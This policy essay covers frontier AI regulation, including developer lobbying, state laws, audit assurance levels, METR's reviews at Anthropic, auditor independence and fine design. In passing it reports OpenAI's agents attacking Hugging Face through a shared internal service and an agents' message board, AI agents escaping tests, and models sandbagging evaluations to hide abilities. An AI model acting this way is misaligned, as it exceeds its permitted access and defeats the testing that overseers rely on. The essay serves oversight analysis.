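Leading developers now support more regulation than they did a year ago. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a federal law in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and a government power to block risky training. He also suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. His plan overlaps with the SAFE AI Act on evaluators. Unlike the June export controls on Anthropic's models, it covers training as well as release.

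OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September its policy chief, Chris Lehane, supported the FRONTIER Act's requirement for independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment, though it supported only parts of the bill.

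Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations told Senate leaders in September that the government, "not AI companies", should set binding safety standards, and that audits should be compulsory and independent. A company can support audits while opposing government standards, so OpenAI's support for audits is a real concession on detecting violations but a smaller one on who decides what companies must do.

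### Do the rules favour the leading companies?

According to Axios, David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had dismissed the September calls for a slowdown, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". His objection has a sound basis in economics, because much of the cost of complying with a rule doesn't depend on a company's size. Suppose a framework, an audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year. That is 1% of revenue for a developer that earns $500 million, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. The larger company could sincerely support the rule and still gain from it.

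The state laws limit this problem by exempting smaller companies from the expensive duties. The California Legislature wrote in SB 53 that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. A new developer whose models stay below 10²⁶ operations has no duties under SB 53, and one that crosses the threshold with less than $500 million in revenue has only the lighter ones. The highest costs would therefore fall on the companies Sacks suspects of wanting the rules. The exemption doesn't help a company that has just passed $500 million, however. Sacks could also fairly reply that a licensing system like the MONITOR Act's might be much harder on newcomers than a framework. During a three-month approval, a company with a single product would lose all its new business, while a large company could keep selling its other models.

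The exemption protects small companies, but it can conflict with safety because a start-up with little revenue can still train a dangerous model. Lawmakers could reduce this conflict by paying part of small developers' testing costs, or by applying the full rules to anyone who trains an exceptionally capable model, as the EU largely does.

Established companies can also benefit from rules that are too weak, and letting them write their own standards already gives them much of what they would lobby for. California removed the audit requirement from its law before passing it, and New York cut its penalties by 90%. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, justified her changes on the legitimate ground that the original bill would have imposed "broad compliance obligations" without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for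 Frontier AI Developers* (2026). These changes don't prove that companies captured the process, but critics of capture should worry about them as much as about burdens on start-ups.

A related risk arises when the same small group of experts moves between companies, think tanks and government. According to Singer and colleagues, one person who worked on their report is now at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports, another is at Anthropic, and an adviser to the report is at OpenAI. Such moves make published rules and outside scrutiny more important. They are not improper, and a state that refused to hire people who understand AI would regulate it badly.

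Sacks's objection is therefore a good reason to examine who pays and who is exempt under each proposal, but not to reject binding rules altogether, since the alternative is self-regulation, in which the leading companies write all the rules.

### Do the state laws conflict?

The other common objection is that a company can't sensibly follow a different AI law in every state. Skadden describes Illinois' law as part of an "emerging patchwork". President Trump raised the objection in a December 2025 executive order, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead of "50 discordant State ones", and told federal agencies to challenge state laws that stood in the way of that standard. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but lawsuits and the threat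 of them may discourage other states from passing AI laws.

Only three states have passed frontier safety laws, and they have deliberately made them similar, so the patchwork of state laws is smaller than the phrase suggests. New York amended its law to bring it closer to California's, and the law firm Latham & Watkins describes Illinois' law as modelled substantially on the other two. Davis Wright Tremaine, another law firm, concludes that the three have effectively created a national standard, since developers will operate their most advanced models in those states and across the country. Dougherty (2026) reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states account for roughly 40% of the American AI market, so few developers could afford to avoid them.

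The remaining differences are mostly extra requirements. Illinois requires an audit and California neither requires nor forbids one, so a developer can satisfy both by hiring an auditor. The developer may also have to report the same incident on different forms for different states, which is inconvenient but doesn't put the laws in conflict. SB 53 reduces this duplication by letting California accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The law also overrides newer local rules on catastrophic risk from frontier models, so Los Angeles and San Francisco can't add their own.

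The objection could become stronger. New York's Department of Financial Services has broad authority to write further rules, which might diverge from California's. If ten more states required audits, each with its own standard for auditors, a developer might pay for the same work many times. Different thresholds would also cause confusion, particularly for companies near them.

A federal law could fix this in two ways. It could set minimum requirements and let states go further, as the December proposals would, which would keep strong state laws but allow some duplication. Or it could replace state laws entirely, which would be simpler for companies but good for the public only if the federal law were at least as strong as the laws it replaced.

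## What would a trustworthy audit require?

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, and the companies in the 2026 Accord have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of December. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits, and that lawmakers are still learning about the pitfalls. One pitfall is that people use "audit" for three different jobs.

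Testers measure what a model can do, for instance by asking it to break into a practice network. Auditors check a company's practices, such as whether staff monitor their tests and follow the company's own release procedure. Certifiers declare that a company meets a standard, which somebody has to write first. Before the break-in at Hugging Face, testers could have shown that OpenAI's models were capable of such an attack. Auditors could have discovered that OpenAI wasn't running its monitoring software on those tests. Certifiers could have done little, because no standard required the monitoring.

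### Looking at the whole company

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits that combine the first two jobs and could eventually support the third. Outside experts with deep access to non-public information would check whether a developer's safety claims are true, and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Not every contributor endorses every claim, and some work for METR, Apollo Research and other organisations that evaluate AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing.

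The audits would cover developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best. They would look for four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, theft of or tampering with models and data, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The proposal mainly concerns companies that keep their model weights private, and much of it doesn't fit models that anyone can download.

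Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's models, computing hardware and management together, because a correct finding about one part can mislead people about the whole. A company may protect its public chatbot well while its staff use a more capable model with fewer safeguards. It may change a filter the week after the audit. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat may still carry it out when other software splits the task into steps that look harmless. A company may also secure the service its customers use but leave the model's weights exposed to theft. The Hugging Face incident had a similar cause, since OpenAI's separate sandboxes all connected to the same internal service.

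### One claim at four levels

An auditor can spend weeks or years checking the same claim. Brundage and colleagues therefore define four AI Assurance Levels, which tell readers how far they can rely on an audit:

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Rough cost | When feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, and some internal information about it | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
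| 2: moderate | Months | Key systems without their safeguards, internal records, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3: high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Continuous | The same, plus the chips themselves and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Perhaps late 2027 |

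The costs are loose guesses, and the last two dates assumed that heavy investment would start soon.

Suppose a developer announces that no internal model exceeded its danger threshold for cyberattacks last year. The developer used ten models internally, and one of them did exceed the threshold.

At level 1, the company chooses which model to hand over, and the auditor tests it for a few weeks. If the company hands over one of the nine safe models, the auditor can honestly report that it found no sign that this model exceeds the threshold. The auditor knows almost nothing about the company's other nine models and relies largely on what the company says about them.

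At level 2, the auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests, reads the records of its decisions and interviews staff. An auditor who picks three of the ten models at random has a 30% chance of including the dangerous one. If the company tested that model carelessly, or reported only its best results, the auditor may well notice. But a level 2 auditor assumes that the sample is representative and that the company isn't actively hiding anything, so they would probably miss an eleventh model left off every list.

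At level 3, the auditor can examine everything and also checks the list itself. One method is compute accounting, which compares the work a company's chips could have done with the work its records account for. If the records account for only 90% of it, the chips may have been idle the rest of the time, or the company may have trained a model in secret. The auditor can now say that the claim is very likely true or very likely false for every large model. A company could still defeat the audit by tampering with the monitoring equipment.

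Level 4 is for readers who assume the company would cheat if it could. Several teams work independently, inspect sites at short notice and test the chips for tampering. Employees can earn a reward for revealing unexplained computing. Brundage and colleagues think rival countries might need this level to verify an agreement with each other.

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That order is sensible, but the claim in the example is about all internal models, and a level 1 audit covers only one. Publishing the claim next to a level 1 audit would therefore encourage readers to believe a claim the auditor hasn't checked.

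Even a level 4 auditor can't fix a badly chosen threshold, because auditors only verify claims, and someone else has to decide which claims are worth making. If a company sets the threshold so high that a model must take down a national power grid to exceed it, its claim that the model is below the threshold may be true but offer little reassurance.

### Access to secrets

Auditors need to see things that developers have good reasons to hide. To find out what a model could do if someone misused it, they have to test it without its safeguards, and may need to retrain it or look at its internal calculations. They also need incident reports, meeting notes and private conversations with staff to find out how the company makes decisions.

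Audits could expose trade secrets, which is a serious objection to them. An auditor who works for several developers could carry an idea from one to another, and stolen model weights would be very valuable to a criminal or a foreign government. But companies already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to attack their systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest borrowing the same methods. Auditors could work on the company's premises, use computers the company issues and monitors, and divide the most sensitive material among team members. Software can also let auditors test a model hosted by the company without seeing its weights or revealing their questions. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only with small models that weren't in commercial use.

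The company shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its next model to pass them. If the company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. Otherwise a company could improve its result by hiding the worst evidence.

An audit also goes out of date. Brundage and colleagues would attach conditions to each finding, such as the model's version and safeguard settings, and withdraw the finding if these changed significantly. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as management once or twice a year, and use software to monitor fast-changing ones continuously. A new training run, a release or an incident would trigger an extra review. The Hugging Face break-in came two weeks after OpenAI's staff investigated the agents' message board, so a yearly audit would probably have missed the whole episode.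 Only a review triggered by an incident would have helped much.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic shows how much access matters. In 2025 Anthropic asked METR to check its argument that two of its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by sabotaging the company's work. Brundage and colleagues count the result, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), among the first level 1 audits.

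METR (2026) published a more critical review in May. Anthropic had argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with this conclusion but not with the evidence for it, which relied partly on a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion from the company's report alone, but other evidence had since shown that the model couldn't do such research. It is useful for any audit to judge the evidence separately from the conclusion, because a company that reaches the right answer by a bad method may get the next one wrong.

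The third case went much deeper. METR's evaluators were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and did about as much work as two and a half full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. By October, six METR employees had desks, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). This resembles a level 2 audit in length and access, but it covered only how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research.

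METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR was very uncertain, and would not have been surprised if the speed-up were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. METR also saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

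The public can't check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the details could help rivals move faster.

That reason deserves some weight, because in Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams that knew each other's capabilities took more risks. Publishing methods for speeding up research could therefore make everyone less safe. But the same facts are commercially valuable, and Anthropic decided which ones to remove. METR protected its readers by securing the right to reveal that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them, and by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It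 also told readers that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert who saw that evidence might therefore have reached a different conclusion.

A regulator could reduce this problem by reading the full report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving an unredacted version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public gets a summary. The redacted details would stay hidden from rivals, and the company would no longer decide alone what to withhold and from whom.

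The access also let METR compare what Anthropic told the public with what it knew privately. In August, Anthropic published a risk report saying that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

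METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its models in July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This resembles the claim about a danger threshold in the earlier example. The company gave the public a firmer answer than its own estimate supported, although nobody had hidden a model or invented a number. Outsiders could not have noticed this without seeing the private version.

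Anthropic deserves credit for letting METR publish the criticism. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company said it wanted evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does, and that they shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate. It has also engaged SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. But all these arrangements are voluntary, so a company that disliked a review could choose not to invite the reviewers back.

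### When staff talk to evaluators

Auditors also depend on employees who can speak freely, because documents rarely record why a team skipped a test. The dispute over the three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October 2026 is partly about contact with METR, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI called the researchers' handling of sensitive information a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

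Outsiders can't settle the dispute without knowing what the researchers shared and which rules applied. Both accounts could be partly true, since a company may authorise an employee to talk to an evaluator but forbid certain details or channels. The uncertainty can still harm an audit, because an engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs may answer the next evaluator's questions more cautiously, whatever the real reason for the dismissals.

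A company and its auditor could agree in advance on rules for what staff may discuss with the auditor, which channels they may use, and how to handle secrets. The company could then punish a real leak, and an employee who followed the rules would have a defence. The law could also forbid retaliation against employees for talking to an evaluator, which the whistleblower rules in California's SB 53 don't mention.

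### The Gujarat experiment

An auditor with full access may still have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on this is an experiment that Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Gujarat already required industrial plants with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who measured its emissions and reported them to the regulator. An auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client to a more lenient competitor.

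The economists took 473 plants and randomly put 233 of them under new rules for two years. The other plants kept the old system. Under the new rules:

- the researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random
- a central fund paid every auditor the same fee, which was high enough to cover an honest audit
- a separate team repeated some of each auditor's measurements without warning
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

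Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if the auditors had made them up. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard.

The plants also cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical variation between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Honest audits therefore changed behaviour in a place where a regulator could act on the results. The experiment can't show which of the new rules mattered most, because the plants got them all at once.

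Some of this does not carry over to AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and an accepted way to measure it, whereas AI auditors have no agreed limit on how dangerous a model may be and often have to invent the test. The experiment also involved hundreds of plants and many interchangeable auditors. If only three organisations can audit a frontier developer, random assignment has few auditors to choose from, and the same auditor will soon return to the same company. Access to a model's weights also reveals far more of a developer's secrets than an air sample reveals of a factory's.

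Repeat measurements should work better for AI than they did for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest inspectors may get different readings. A second AI auditor can test an exact copy of the model the first one tested, with the same instructions and settings. If their results differ widely, at least one auditor has probably made a mistake.

### Who should pay and choose the auditor?

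Under the 2026 Accord, companies choose and pay their own auditors, as they did under the old system in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues cite the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. In other fields, auditors often worry about their independence if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of their fees. An audit firm that worked only for six frontier developers and charged them all the same would get about 17% of its fees from each.

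Refusing payment from AI companies reduces the pressure on an auditor but doesn't remove it. METR takes no money from the companies, but it depends on them for access, and it admitted that worry about discouraging future invitations had affected how it wrote about OpenAI. A legal right of access would do more for METR's independence than a fee from another source.

A pooled fund would come closest to the Gujarat reforms. Every large developer would pay a levy, and an independent body would use the money to assign and pay auditors. No developer could then reward a friendly auditor with another contract. But if the industry ran the fund, the companies could still choose lenient auditors together, so the public would need a say in who runs it. Insurers are another possibility because they lose money when they underestimate a risk, though some currently refuse to cover harm from AI at all.

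The state could also choose auditors or employ its own. This would give auditors the most authority, but governments struggle to match the industry's pay and keep up with its methods. Brundage and colleagues also worry about concentrating too much power over AI in one institution. They prefer private auditors overseen by a public body that can inspect their work and revoke their accreditation, much as the United States has supervised the auditors of public companies since Enron.

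Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield went further in 2019 and proposed regulatory markets. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and each AI company would have to hire one of them. These regulators could have more power than an auditor, including the power to fine companies. They would compete to find better and cheaper methods, but they might also compete to be lenient, depending largely on what the government rewards.

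*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a mathematical model to compare two ways of paying private regulators. A "bounty" pays them only when they catch unsafe conduct. A "vigilant" incentive pays them unless the government finds that they missed unsafe conduct they should have caught. The bounty fails in the model, even though it sounds tougher.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose good testing tools cost a regulator 1 unit for each company, and the government offers 2 units. The companies can see whether their regulator has good tools, and behave safely only if it does. Under the bounty, a regulator with good tools loses 1 unit because the companies behave safely and it catches nobody. A regulator with useless tools also catches nobody but spends nothing, so regulators don't buy good tools and companies take risks. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator with good tools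 gets 2 units even though it catches nobody, and keeps 1 after paying for the tools. A regulator with useless tools misses the unsafe conduct and gets nothing, so buying good tools is now the more profitable choice.

The vigilant incentive works only if the government can discover what a regulator missed, so Bova and colleagues stress that the government must keep its own strong capacity to monitor AI. They also warn that very generous payments can lead to too much regulation when the risks are low. Their simulated market has 50 regulators and 50 AI companies, far more than frontier AI has, and the results describe a model, not real regulators. Still, the results give a reason not to judge auditors by how many violations they find.

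California has begun to build a market of this kind. In September 2026 its governor signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of AI auditors. StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that AB 1405 also sets standards for auditors' independence, transparency and integrity. But the basic conflict remains if a developer can still choose the registered auditor it likes best.

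### Evaluators inside the companies

On 7 December 2026, California Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which would require large AI developers to accept state-assigned evaluators inside their companies. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before using them internally, not only before release (Bauer-Kahan, *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act*, 2026).

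The bill would replace several weak parts of SB 53. Its strictest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research, so a start-up with huge investments and little revenue could no longer avoid them. It would also lower the compute threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Companies would have to report critical incidents, including losses of control like those of summer 2026, within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The state could then have known about the OpenAI agents' message board by 28 June, 13 days before the attack on Hugging Face began, and California's Office of Emergency Services could have issued an emergency order to contain the incident.

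Evaluators who work inside a company can notice a rushed test while there is still time to stop it, but they may also grow close to the people they watch. Boeing's 737 MAX is an imperfect example of this risk, because Boeing employed the people who checked the aircraft for the government, whereas state-assigned evaluators would not owe their position to the developer. California could reduce the remaining risk by moving evaluators between companies and having a second team repeat some of their work, as in Gujarat.

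California Attorney General Rob Bonta is a co-sponsor of the bill, and at least one OpenAI employee has publicly backed it. Mowshowitz strongly endorses it, on the assumption that legislators will fix its technical problems. The bill may not pass, and it could change a good deal before a final vote. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that some of California's new proposals could conflict with the draft federal override of state AI laws if Congress adopts that draft as written.

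### Too few experts and unproven tests

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR's study of Anthropic took about half a year of one person's work. Giving a dozen developers four such studies a year, one for each kind of risk, would take about 25 people working full-time. The field could probably manage that, although many studies would be larger and not every evaluator can do every job. Permanent teams inside each company would need far more people. A law that demanded them immediately might produce auditors who can fill in a form but can't recognise a dangerous result. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly says in the EconoTimes report that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

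Many of the best candidates for auditor have worked for frontier developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar shareholders from leading an audit of a company they own shares in, but let them help with a narrow technical task if they disclose the conflict. This is a reasonable compromise for a young field, provided the lead auditor understands the work well enough to challenge these shareholders.

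Immature tests are a harder problem. Models may have seen the test questions during training, or may deliberately do badly to hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging. A weak tester may also miss an ability that a determined criminal would find. Auditors can test models in several ways and publish how hard they tried. They can also check many practices without a perfect measure of danger. For example, they can look at records and software settings to see whether a company monitors its internal tests.

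Poor tests do more harm when people trust the results too much. Financial auditors have long struggled with the public's belief that a clean audit rules out fraud, though they never promised that it does. AI companies could benefit from the same misunderstanding. Brundage and colleagues think an audit could help a company prove in court that it took reasonable care. King and Lenox suspected that this kind of protection attracted polluting companies to the chemical industry's programme. A careless developer could therefore use a short audit of one model as an easy defence. To prevent this, auditors should state on the first page of their report what they examined, what the company withheld, how much they took on trust, and when the findings expire.

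## Which penalties would change a developer's decision?

Whether a penalty changes a developer's decision depends on how large it is, how much the developer gains from the breach, and how likely the regulator is to find out. If a developer earns more by skipping a required safety test than it loses when an auditor discovers the breach, it has no financial reason to run the next test.

### How large a fine has to be

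The basic rule comes from the economist Gary Becker. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people break a law when they expect to gain more that way than by spending their time and money on something else. For a company that cares only about its average profit, a fine deters a breach if

*p* × *F* > *G*

where *p* is the chance that the regulator detects the breach and imposes the fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *G* is what the company gains from the breach.

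Suppose a developer can earn an extra $500 million by releasing a model before it has finished a test that the law requires. If the regulator has a 20% chance of catching and fining the developer, the fine must be more than $2.5 billion, because 20% of $2.5 billion is $500 million. The average cost of the breach to the developer is:

| Fine | 20% chance of a fine | 50% chance | Certain fine |
|---|---|---|---|
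| $1 million | $0.2 million | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| $1.5 billion | $300 million | $750 million | $1.5 billion |
| $2.5 billion | $500 million | $1.25 billion | $2.5 billion |

California, New York and Illinois can seek at most $1 million for a first violation. A fine of that size wouldn't deter this breach even if the regulator were certain to detect it, because the developer would lose only 0.2% of its $500 million gain, unless a court counted hundreds of separate violations. The European Union can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, which is $1.5 billion for a developer with a turnover of $50 billion. That fine would deter the breach if the chance of a sanction were greater than one in three, since the expected fine would then exceed the gain.

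The same maximum fine can be effective or useless depending on how likely audits are to catch a breach, so legislators need to design fines and audits together. Lawsuits and lost customers also add to what a breach costs a developer, and the fine can be smaller if a breach would badly embarrass the company.

Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, a survey of the economics of enforcement, base the fine on the harm instead of the gain, setting it at the harm divided by the chance of detection. A company would then break the rule only if it gained more than everyone else lost. This is a better target in principle, but a regulator can estimate the profit from an early release much more easily than the chance of a catastrophe. In practice, therefore, a breach should cost the company, on average, at least as much as it gains.

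### Frequent audits or enormous fines?

Under Becker's rule, a small chance of a huge fine deters as well as a large chance of a moderate one. It is also cheaper, because detection requires staff and courts, while a fine only transfers money. A government might therefore be tempted to audit AI developers rarely and threaten them with ruinous fines.

Becker shows that raising the chance of punishment deters risk-seeking people more than raising its size by the same proportion. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) describes the founders of technology start-ups as unusually optimistic, overconfident and tolerant of risk. If this is true of the people who run AI companies, a 50% chance of a $1.5 billion fine should deter them more than a 5% chance of a $15 billion fine, although both cost $750 million on average.

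Fines also deter less when the regulator makes mistakes. Suppose a regulator investigates half of all developers and can fine each one $1.5 billion. Among those it investigates, it wrongly clears 20% of the guilty and wrongly fines 10% of the innocent. A developer that follows the rule then expects to pay $75 million on average, and one that breaks it expects to pay $600 million. Breaking the rule adds $525 million in expected fines, slightly more than a $500 million gain from the breach. If the regulator wrongly fined 20% of the innocent developers it investigated, the breach would add only $450 million, and the fine would no longer deter a developer that stood to gain $500 million. Polinsky and Shavell explain that punishing the innocent weakens deterrence because obeying the law then offers less protection.

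Rare but severe fines also make each mistake more damaging. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model applicants who can fake information, for example to get a loan. In one example with a fixed penalty, an applicant lies about their assets when the lender has a 5% chance of noticing, but earns a genuine qualification when the chance is 40%. A lender that doesn't suffer from its own false accusations prefers harsh penalties and little checking, whereas society does better with more checking and milder penalties. A regulator that can fine companies without explaining itself may also be tempted to punish harshly and check little.

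Regulators can use data to choose which AI developers to audit, but they should also keep checking those with clean records, especially since a new model can change the risk within weeks. When New York City used data to predict which buildings had been illegally divided into smaller flats, the share of inspections that led to an order to vacate rose from 13% to more than 70%. But Che, Kim and Mierendorff (2026), in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment*, warn that inspectors learn only about the places they inspect. In their model, inspectors who stop checking whenever the latest data look safe do no better in the long run than inspectors who ignore the data. Regulators should also keep their audit plans secret, because the benefit of using data disappears in the model if companies know everything the inspectors know.

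### When the harm is too large to pay for

A company can't pay a fine larger than everything it owns, so the threat of a fine for causing a catastrophe may not deter it. Polinsky and Shavell describe a partial remedy in which regulators punish the dangerous act instead of waiting for the harm. For example, a regulator can fine a company for storing chemicals in a substandard tank even if the tank hasn't leaked.

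The developer in the earlier example could spend $1 billion on delaying a model to cut the chance of a $1 trillion accident by half a percentage point. Skipping the delay therefore causes $5 billion of harm on average. If the regulator has a 20% chance of detecting that decision, a fine of $25 billion would make the company count the full harm. The company could pay that, but not a $1 trillion fine equal to the harm of the accident, because it has only $100 billion to lose. If the chance of detection is 50%, a $10 billion fine is enough. Better audits therefore also keep fines within the company's means by lowering the fine needed.

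A maximum fine based on turnover rises in proportion as a company grows, but it is too low for a start-up with little revenue, since 3% of a $100 million turnover is only $3 million. The EU's alternative maximum of €15 million helps a little. A legislature could do better by linking the maximum to the cost of training the model, which is large even for a developer without customers.

### When a fine becomes a price

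A fine can make a breach more common. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. After four weeks of observation, six centres chosen at random introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then about $2.70, for each child collected at least ten minutes late. Late collections at these centres rose from an average of 8 a week per centre before the fine to about 16 while it was in place. Late collections did not increase at the other four centres. When the six centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks, parents kept coming late as often as they had while it was in place.

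Gneezy and Rustichini suggest that the parents took the fine to be the worst the centre would do if they were often late. Before the fine was announced, they didn't know what would happen, and the centre might have excluded their child.

Executives at an AI company might likewise come to see a $1 million fine as the cost of an early release. The comparison has limits, because the parents' offence was minor and the fine was tiny. Gneezy and Rustichini think a very large fine would probably have stopped all the parents from coming late. Besides imposing large fines, the law can make clear that paying a fine doesn't buy permission to break the rule. The developer would still have to run the missing test, pay again for each day of delay, and face a more serious sanction if it repeated the breach.

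### When a fine encourages secrecy

Larger fines give companies a stronger reason to hide violations. Polinsky and Shavell would offer a lower fine to those who report their own. With a 50% chance of detection and a $1.5 billion fine, a developer that hides a breach expects to pay $750 million. If the fine for a reported breach is $740 million, the developer does slightly better by reporting it, but still pays more than the $500 million it gained from the breach. The regulator saves the cost of an investigation and may hear about the problem in time to contain it.

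The discount for coming forward fails if the company can easily hide what it did. If deleting records cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the company expects to pay only $150 million and has no reason to come forward. The law therefore also needs to protect whistleblowers, prevent staff from quietly deleting records, and penalize concealment separately.

Many incidents don't involve a breach of the rules, since an AI agent may escape from a test even when the developer has taken every required precaution. A developer that reports such an incident promptly and fully should not be fined for it. The law could go further and bar the regulator from using a developer's report as evidence for a fine. The regulator would still need to be able to use other evidence, because otherwise a reckless company could protect itself by being the first to report an incident.

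Another weakness of fines on companies is that shareholders bear most of the cost, while the executive who approved the release may already have collected a bonus. Polinsky and Shavell note that a company can discipline its employees only through their pay and their jobs, which may not be enough when employees can do far more harm than they could ever pay for. The threat of prison can be useful in such cases.

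In AI, personal liability is probably most justified for false statements to the regulator. A named executive could sign each safety report, as executives sign public companies' accounts, and knowingly signing a false one would be a crime. Executives would also need a duty to make reasonable checks, because otherwise they could protect themselves by not asking questions. A criminal law that also covered honest misjudgements about a new technology could do more harm than good, because capable people might refuse safety jobs and engineers might stop writing down their doubts.

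### Lawsuits and compulsory insurance

Victims can also sue, so the regulator doesn't have to discover every breach. According to Polinsky and Shavell, private lawsuits work well when victims know who harmed them. If an AI agent deletes a business's files, the business knows which company to sue, but the family of someone killed by a biological weapon may never find out whether a model helped make it.

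A court can hold a developer liable only for harm caused by its negligence, or for all the harm its model causes (strict liability). Under strict liability, the court doesn't have to decide how much testing was enough. The developer also has to consider the harm when it decides how widely to release a model, not only how carefully. But strict liability doesn't solve the problem of a company that can't pay for the harm it causes.

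The law could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer has to pay for accidents, so it has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more, and refuse to cover the worst. On the other hand, a company with insurance has less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard, and applies the answer to frontier AI. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which didn't fund the research, but the article is candid about the obstacles:

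| Condition that favours insurance | Frontier AI |
|---|---|
| Companies would otherwise take too little care | Probably met for catastrophes, because of competition and overconfidence |
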